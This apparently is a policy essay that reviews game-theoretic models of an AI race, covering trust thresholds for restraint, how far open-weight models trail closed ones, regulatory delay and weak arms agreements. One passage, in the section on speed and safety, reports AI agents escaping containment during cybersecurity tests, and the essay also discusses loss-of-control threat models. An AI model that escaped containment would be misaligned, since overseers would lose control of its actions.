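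The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, although much of the argument for racing is about the horror of losing. The severity of losing does affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back, so a government that dreads a rival's victory may have good reason to race even in a stag hunt. At a doom probability of 20%, if losing is no worse than the present, a country should hold back when it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that chance must be at least 71%.

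*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Even officials who take extinction seriously could reason this way. In this simple model, once the rival is certain to build, building too is better at any probability of doom below 100%, because the danger exists either way and only the winner is undecided.

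### The case for a stag hunt

Supporters of a race often say that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes this is true and argues that it makes racing foolish. If one country were about to gain the power to disarm its rivals, they might attack its data centres first. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be strong enough to threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country as well as its rivals, which could end liberal democracy in the United States. So two rival countries should both prefer mutual restraint, and neither would want to race if it trusted the other to hold back.

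The first two dangers should worry any government that believes the premise about military advantage. The third might not, because a leader who expected to control the superintelligence could find that outcome attractive. But a government that accepts the premise and thinks losing control is very unlikely might not worry much about the second danger either.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives each country 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, one country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, the lone cooperator gets the 2. Each country would then do better by cooperating whatever its rival did, so there would be no dilemma. The table matches the stag hunt in their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first, so that the lone cooperator gets 0 and the lone defector gets 2.

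Read that way, it shows how much trust restraint needs. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when

10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q), so q ≥ 1/9.

Restraint is the better choice for a country if there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will also hold back. This supports the paper's claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, since inspectors would only have to bring the chance of cheating below 89%. But the result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, each country would need a 50% chance that the other would hold back.

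Another example in the same paper implies that a state needs much more confidence in its rival's restraint. In it, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control at 10%. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman agree that a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if the chance of China building superintelligence were below 10%, so it would need to be more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint. The threshold was only 11% in the table, where a state that races alone gets a fifth of what mutual restraint would bring. It is higher here because racing is a fairly reliable way to avoid defeat.

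Choosing a different payoff can just as easily give the opposite answer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the race a prisoner's dilemma and measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety research slows capability down, so each country does as little of it as it can. This measure leaves out catastrophe, the main reason to stop, so it is no surprise that racing comes out ahead. Taken literally, the formula even gives deadlock when the multiple is below 1, because two countries that advance together then both gain.

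### Four worlds

A more detailed model, from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, includes catastrophe and makes its weight the main variable. They set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's self-interest. (Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely.) In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none.

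Their model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of catastrophe on a scale where a safe win counts as 1. The fourth, σ, stands for technological uncertainty, and in practice it sets how much luck there is in the result. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

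P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races against a pausing rival gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the two states are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, this advantage raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The next table shows the model's expected payoff for one of two equal states when W is 1.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
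|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. At a cost of 3, each state should do what it expects the other to do. At a cost of 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, though only slightly.

Roussel and colleagues derive formulas for where these changes happen. Let P now be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the level of safety while racing (0.85) and B = (1 − s)/σ, which here is 1.5. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival once C reaches

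W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1,

and will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches

sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For equal states, 1 − P is 0.5. The first formula then gives 1 × 0.777 × 0.5 / 0.15 − 1, or about 1.59, and the second gives 0.85 × 3.482 × 0.5 / 0.15 − 1, or about 8.86.

| Equal states | Racing dominates below | Pausing dominates above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
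| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

The paper calls the region below the first threshold Preemption, the region between the two Trust, and the region above the second Safe Harmony. Both thresholds fall when winning brings a smaller advantage, because there is less to race for. They also fall when luck matters more in the race, because cutting corners helps less.

How much a state must trust its rival before pausing depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state that puts the cost of catastrophe at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to 48% at a cost of 3 and to 3% at a cost of 8. A treaty with weak inspections might therefore persuade very worried governments to pause, but not moderately worried ones.

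The fourth world, Subversion, arises when the states are unequal. Suppose the gap is 0.2, with W still at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. When the cost of catastrophe is below about 1.35, both race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's lead is safe enough that it would rather avoid the danger, while the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone. Above 3.56 both pause, and the leader doesn't have to trust the laggard, since it would pause even if the laggard raced.

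A clear lead can thus make a pause easier or harder. At a cost of 5, these unequal states can pause without the trust that two equal states would need. At a cost of 2, equal states could agree to pause if they trusted each other enough, but in the unequal case the laggard would break the agreement even if it were certain the leader was keeping it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also finds that being behind can encourage risk-taking. People playing a game about AI development were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Officials with advisers and more time may behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an important exception. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind has little capability, that state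 does not use a risky technology unless it closes the gap.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between the United States and China, finds that domestic rules can also raise global risk if they slow the leader near the end of AI's most rapid development. The risk rises because the follower can then catch up when both countries have very capable systems.

### How much of the race is about the prize

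States race partly because they want to win and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes using a model of three competing AI companies. The model covers the period from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that slowed all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

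Most of that difference in risk seems to come from the prize. Over 90% of it would disappear if companies no longer gained by beating one another but still ignored the danger they posed to others. The prize's share is smaller if Gan first makes companies account for that danger, and it averages 65% over both orders. If catastrophe at full speed is only 25% likely, the average is 44%. These figures are less reliable than they look, because Gan assumed how fast companies race and then set the weight of the prize to produce that speed.

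In the same model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. This still reduces risk, though much less than a common rule would. Applying the result to states requires some care, since companies in the same country compete for customers, while a government may care more about its army than about revenue.

Even so, both this model and the one by Roussel and colleagues suggest that making victory less valuable would help. Rivals can also change the payoffs directly, for example with payments for restraint or sanctions for racing.

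### What a pause means

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of getting superintelligence first and making it safe. If both pause, one of them still develops superintelligence. Mathematically, "pausing" is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt, which doesn't match the paper's description of it as temporarily stopping development to maximise safety.

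Whether a pause means stopping matters most in Safe Harmony, the world where a state has reason to pause even if it doesn't trust its rival to do the same. A state there pauses against a racer because a pausing state is still in the race and might win, which would prevent the catastrophe. If pausing meant stopping, the racer would have no competitor and the pause would prevent nothing.

Suppose that a state that pauses cannot win, and that a mutual halt is worth 0.5 to each state, the same as a mutual pause in the original model. If the states are equal and W is 1, racing against a halted rival is better than halting when the harm from a catastrophe is below about 2.33. Above that, the states are in a stag hunt, however great the harm. A moratorium would still be possible, but neither state should halt if it is sure the other will race. Even at a harm of 10, where pausing requires no trust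 in the original model, a state should halt only if it thinks there is at least a 27% chance that its rival will too.

The 15% risk is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. That shows widespread concern, but it is not an average estimate, and the surveys did not cover how much of the danger would come from racing. In the model, the figure also sets how much faster a racer moves, so raising it increases both the danger and the speed advantage that tempts states to race.

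These decisions can also change over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern if each company responds only to the current positions of both companies and safety research. At moderate risk, both racing and restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint can. In the restrained pattern, a leader may get ahead of safety research for a while and then stop until safety research or its rival catches up, while a company that is behind keeps racing.

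The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt can arise even when players choose more than once. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not remove the racing equilibrium. Two companies that expect each other to race may still do so when safety is improving nearly as quickly as AI can advance. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although the players in their model want only profit.

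### When leaders see different dangers

The RAND study assumes that both countries judge the risks and rewards alike. In practice, one government may be much less worried than the other, and that can be enough to make both race. Take two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' original model, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. One puts the cost of catastrophe at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would join a mutual pause, but it knows the first will race. It would pause alone only if it put the cost at about 8.86 or higher, so it races too.

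Better inspections wouldn't help here, since the second state already knows what the first will do. The second state would have to persuade the first that the danger is greater than it thinks, or change the rewards. This is one reason scientific evidence about loss of control could matter to diplomacy, though it may achieve little if only one side believes it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order, and his statements since have sometimes shown more worry and sometimes less. Polls also measure the public's fears, whereas the payoffs in these models are those of whoever makes the decision. A president who expects to leave office before the worst could happen may discount that risk, and may gain at home from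 appearing to win.

Much military AI poses no risk of a catastrophe that both sides would share. If a drone chooses the wrong target, it harms the people it hits and perhaps the army that sent it, but the rival's leaders have no reason to fear that mistake as they would an uncontrolled superintelligence. In the RAND model, the shared cost is then close to zero, and any advantage from being first produces a prisoner's dilemma. AI in nuclear command is different, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys both countries. A government could therefore be in a stag hunt over superintelligence and a prisoner's dilemma over drones at the same time, and arguments about extinction will not persuade it to limit the drones.

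### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors found that letting each side see how far the other had got could make things worse, even though it might seem likely to make them race less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that the effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning.

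States that learn they are far apart tend to relax, because the laggard can't catch up by cutting corners and the leader doesn't need to cut them. States that learn they are close compete harder. In highly decisive races between bitter rivals, the added competition outweighs the relaxation, so public knowledge of each side's position is more dangerous than secrecy. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness becomes the more dangerous option above a decisiveness of 6. Their measure of decisiveness is the inverse of σ in the four-worlds model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, well within the range where openness is more dangerous. Kreps's argument that a more open AI race might be safer would therefore hold only if small leads did not count for too much.

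They illustrate the two effects with historical cases, rating how much risk the state that was behind took on.

| | Capabilities secret | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the space race |
| **Large gap** | High: the missile race of the 1950s | Low: states without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, the Soviets hoped that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did think the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Had the Soviets shown their real strength, Americans might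 have felt less need to hurry. This may not have been a case of secrecy, though, because American planners believed they knew roughly what the Soviets had and were wrong. South Africa is an awkward example too. It kept its bomb hidden and no rival raced to match it, but the superpowers were so far ahead that they had no need to.

The early history of the atomic bomb shows that decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank and a bomb began to look achievable, American scientists started to conceal their work and the government spent far more on building one. In 1945 the government went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that it could ignite the atmosphere.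 If AI follows this pattern, states may find restraint easiest while they are unsure what would work.

Secrecy causes a different problem once states have agreed to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide new capabilities for a time before using them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their level of safety only once, so they can't catch a cheat and respond. They can only learn who is ahead. Two governments that had agreed to stop would each need to know whether the other had stopped, but they might be calmer if they didn't know exactly how far the other had got.

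## Whether regulation costs a state its lead

Rules on AI threaten a state's lead only if they slow its developers and the lost time matters. Models of an AI race usually include both assumptions, because they treat safety as time-consuming. How much time safety takes, and what a rival can do with that time, are factual questions.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of dropping oversight to win the race and tidying up afterwards. Abiri argues that it rests on three assumptions. A burst of unregulated speed must produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase. Rules must slow developers enough to matter. And arriving first must bring more security than the haste takes away. (Abiri labels the second the "Low Drag Assumption", although it holds that rules cause a lot of drag.)

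### How long a lead lasts

Chinese AI developers have caught up quickly with American ones, as Abiri points out, although there are reasons to expect a lead to last. Few companies could afford the $100 billion that OpenAI thought its largest proposed data centre could cost. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and customers who build their work around one company's models find it hard to switch. Yet on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The exam result probably exaggerates the change, since a leader that already answers most questions correctly has little room to pull further ahead.

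*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on a general index of AI capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

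Other researchers have measured the gap in different ways. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of hacking skill for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

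| Source | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, recent open models | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

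The gap is widest on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public ones. It also seems wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a military planner than most of what a general index covers. The estimates show no steady trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Even the models' ranking depends on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader.

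The American lead may be longer than these figures indicate, because American companies may have stronger models they haven't released, though Chinese companies may too. Beijing has also drafted export controls that Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, sees as a possible turn away from open models. If Beijing adopts them, Chinese companies may stop releasing their best models' weights.

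Followers catch up partly because costs fall. According to Abiri, matching the performance of GPT-3, an early language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Some followers may also copy. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese developer DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) answers such charges in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* by noting that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have found a way around those defences, so this one release can't settle whether Chinese developers copy.

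If copying explains much of the catching up, guarding models would lengthen a lead more reliably than dropping safety rules. Keeping an advantage in chips would help too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. The advantage in chips could last much longer than a lead in models, but it does not come from a lack of regulation.

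### When a few months matter

A short lead can support arguments both for and against regulation. If a rival can match a new model in three months, it will soon match whatever a company gained by skipping safety tests. A follower gains even less by deregulating if its pace depends on how fast it can copy the leader. But a three-month delay could erase a three-month lead, while it would shorten a two-year lead by only an eighth.

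A rule's effect on a state's lead depends largely on whether it causes a single delay or a lasting slowdown. Suppose a company must test each model for a month before release. Its releases come a month later, but the delays do not add up if the company can train its next model during the tests. A rule that made research 10% slower would set the company back 1.2 months a year and erase a three-month lead in two and a half years if its rival kept its pace. A rival that relied on copying would slow down as well, and the gap would stay about the same.

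The best argument for fearing even a short delay is that AI may soon speed up AI research. Suppose the leading company's AI lets it do research ten times as fast, and its rival gains the same ability three months later. In those three months the leader does as much work as it would have done in 30 months at the old pace. The rival then moves equally fast and stays three months behind, but that gap now represents 30 months of progress at the old pace. If the AI also keeps making research faster, the gap in capability grows even though the gap in time does not. A rule that delayed the leader by three months just before the speedup would have erased its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* reached a similar conclusion about rules that slow the leader late in AI's development.

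On this view, how quickly rivals caught up in 2024 is a poor guide to what comes next. There is a modest sign that progress is speeding up. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's index. But one good release could have other causes, and even if an AI can plan experiments quickly, running them still takes time on scarce chips.

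The leader would also have to keep its rival from stealing the AI that does the research, and turn its capability into power before the rival caught up. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that Abiri discusses, China steals an advanced American model in early 2027. Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear power could still retaliate against a rival with more advanced AI, which is another reason to doubt that a few months would be decisive. A government that still expects such a speed-up has reason to fear delay, but also reason to fear losing control, because it would have less time to notice a fault.

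A lead of a few months can already matter in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. The company gave selected defenders access first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Less than seven months later, Epoch AI published a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six versions at about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, but it shows that attackers were not far behind. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says that AI's cyber risks began to materialise that month with a flood of critical flaws.

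The lead was useful in this case because Anthropic held its model back while defenders worked. A rule requiring staged release would cost a company some sales, but it could make a short lead more valuable to the country.

### How much rules slow developers

Regulation can cost a company money, delay the release of its products or delay the research behind them. A government worried about its lead in capability should care most about delayed research, although lost sales can also leave a company with less to spend on research.

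Compliance costs are unlikely to be the main problem for the largest developers. A compliance department of 500 people at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, or 0.2% of the price of a $100 billion data centre. Smaller companies can less easily afford such costs. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. A similar burden on AI could leave the leading developers with fewer competitors, which might weaken a country's position later.

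Abiri, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. That is twice the gap Raschka measured between Kimi and the leading closed models. But Baidu had unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023, and China's rules for such services took effect only in August. By 4 September eleven companies had approval, and by March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services. Baidu therefore seems to have spent much of the six months waiting for the rules to take effect. The delay also applied only to public release, so Baidu could continue its research in the meantime.

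In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 2026 interrupted releases more abruptly. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the letter was vague. They say it was a response to a demonstration that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, a weakness they attribute to every advanced model. According to Raschka's dates, however, a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, was publicly available by 1 September, about eleven weeks after Bloomberg published the letter. The order seems to have interrupted sales without stopping development. A standard known in advance might have done less damage, because a company could have prepared for it.

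Neither case shows how long a safety rule delays the training of an advanced model, and Abiri doesn't measure this either. There is also little evidence that AI rules speed development up. Abiri cites IBM's report that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it took to clear data by about 60%. But IBM chose those standards and reported the result itself, so its experience may not predict the effect of a law. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as early evidence about AI rules. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main spur to growth.

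Europe's weaker technology industry doesn't settle the question either. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes this weakness mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford was writing about European digital regulation broadly, including privacy and competition law, so the argument applies only indirectly to safety rules for the most advanced models.

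The best-known evidence that regulation can help an industry comes from environmental law. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed standards can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. In a 2017 review of later research, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technologies. These results make it less plausible that safety rules must cripple an industry. They are weak evidence about AI, however, because a delay that a carmaker can recover from over ten years might matter a great deal in a race measured in months.

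Drug regulation raises the same difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines. Abiri presents this as proof that a well-funded regulator can be fast. But if an AI model had to go through a 9.9-month review before release, the review would still take more than three times as long as Raschka's gap.

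Financial regulation offers a quicker model. Britain's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new products under supervision, cut the average time needed for authorisation by 40%. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been stronger from the start. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues estimate a smaller increase in funding, of 15%.

### Whether rules would burden the United States more

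Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue mainly that even a modest delay could matter if it affected only one side. They assume that China would cheat and that it would gain from slowing others because it is behind in chips and in the most capable models.

Dodge and Hochberg add that arms control can leave the honest side ignorant, because a state that stops working on a forbidden weapon also stops learning about it, while a cheat continues to learn. Cooperation could also spread the technology. Under President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. For these reasons, they want the United States to deny its rivals chips and develop AI as quickly as possible.

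Their argument is strongest against a treaty that limits development without reliable inspection. If the United States were three months ahead and stopped for a year while China secretly continued at its old pace, China would finish the year nine months ahead. China would gain less if it had been relying on copying American models, but the American government could not safely count on that.

The argument is weaker against domestic rules on products. China has such rules too, and Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that analysts there worried they might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. But Beijing adjusts its rules with competition in mind. It dropped a proposed licensing requirement from the final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. An American government could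 adjust its rules in the same way without giving up regulation.

### Whether speed makes a state safer

Even if rules slow a state down, it may gain something worthwhile from the extra time. Officials who favour racing doubt this. For example, Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that "speed wins".

Armies have reasons to tolerate some unreliability, since a weapon that works most of the time may be better than none and military life is dangerous anyway. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) notes that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. But rushing development can add to these deaths. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, killed 30 service members. Under deadline pressure,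 the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift as it sinks into its own downwash. Vortex ring state later caused one of the crashes, which killed 19.

An AI failure could spread further than an aircraft crash, because every copy of a model can share the same fault. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during tests of the agents' cybersecurity skills, according to Ben Hayum of CNAS. An army that deployed such a system before anyone found the fault could harm its own networks or start a fight it did not want.

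A company that neglects security to release sooner may also shorten the lead it was trying to protect, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the capability without the cost of training. A rival can also use the product itself. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into about four of them. Dodge and Hochberg cite this as evidence of Chinese bad faith, and it is also a reason to require companies to check who is using their models and for what.

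Such safeguards offer less protection when a rival's models lack them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or dangerous biology. If a similar model without safeguards appears a few months after a guarded one, the safeguards delay misuse by only those months. The delay can still be useful if defenders use it to fix software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders.

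Abiri goes further and argues that deregulation fails on security grounds in the near, medium and long term. The near-term threat is disinformation, which Abiri would fight with labels on synthetic media, transparency about what platforms promote and liability for harm. These measures could help and would hardly slow the training of an advanced model, so a government can regulate many civilian products without risking its lead. It doesn't follow that the government could safely accept a cap on training or a ban on a weapon.

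Limits on weapons create a different disadvantage. If one army requires a person to approve each strike and its enemy does not, the enemy may be able to act first. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if an opponent's machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Better testing would make American weapons more reliable, but it would not remove the delay caused by human approval.

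Scharre fears that both armies would then automate more and more, until events moved too fast for either government to control. Automated trading has similarly contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, and regulators now require exchanges to halt trading when prices move too quickly. Rival armies have no regulator, so they would have to agree on such halts themselves.

### Whether AI is an arms race

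Scharre nevertheless argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race in the usual sense. He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which rivals of similar strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing. Defence budgets have historically grown by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget.

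AI's share of the Pentagon's budget was still roughly 1% when Scharre later spoke to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. Doubling AI spending in a single year would raise the total budget by only 1%. AI therefore does not appear to be driving American defence spending at anything like the rate Wallace had in mind, although a full test would need figures for China too.

Defence budgets, however, leave out most investment in AI. American private investment in AI reached $109 billion in 2024. Scharre thought that counting private investment would weaken the case for calling AI competition an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* likewise describes companies that pursue profit and do not build weapons. But an army that quickly adopts commercial models, as the Pentagon plans to, can gain a capability that barely appears in its budget and that Wallace's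 test would therefore not detect.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which can apply even when neither side spends much. In the interview with Rodriguez he describes the rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organisations learn to use AI well. His history of industrialisation supports this view. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialised slowly, raised its own by 7%. If AI follows that pattern, a rule that for decades kept hospitals, factories and armies from using it would set a country back far more than one that delayed a new model by a few weeks.

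## How weak agreements can intensify competition

Governments most readily sign agreements that require them to give up little. Such an agreement may only record what its members were already doing, which is usually harmless and sometimes useful. But it can also push rivals to compete harder in whatever it leaves unrestricted, or lead one of them to overestimate its own safety. Arms control offers examples of both the harm and the benefit, sometimes in the same treaty.

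### Why agreements shrink

A treaty usually binds only the states that consent to it, so the least willing state has a great deal of influence over its terms. In a 1980 book on fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal wrote that if every important state must agree, and each judges a proposal by its own gains alone, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He called this the law of the least ambitious program. For example, if three countries would accept cuts of up to 50%, 30% and 5% in some weapon, they will reach a lowest-common-denominator agreement in which each cuts by 5%.

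Hovi and Sprinz argue in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law applies less widely than people often assume. Underdal accepted that other states can win over a reluctant one with arguments, payments or pressure. In the 1980s Britain was the European Community member least willing to accept limits on pollution from large power plants. The other members compensated Britain's allies until it stood alone, and it gave way. Underdal later added that only states the agreement cannot do without have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect without the United States. An agreement on the most advanced AI could hardly do without either the United States or China.

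The law also assumes that states start with no agreement. Once a rule exists and removing it requires everyone's consent, the party that most wants the rule can keep it in place. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked sanctions on Iraq, but once the sanctions were adopted, any of them could block their removal. A weak rule may therefore be hard to weaken as well as to strengthen. This offers less protection in arms control, where treaties usually let a state leave after giving notice.

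Weak agreements can look more successful than they are, because states have little reason to break them. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states keep most of their treaties even though punishment is rare, and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied with a story about school orchestras. An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it plays easier music. High compliance may likewise mean that a treaty required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

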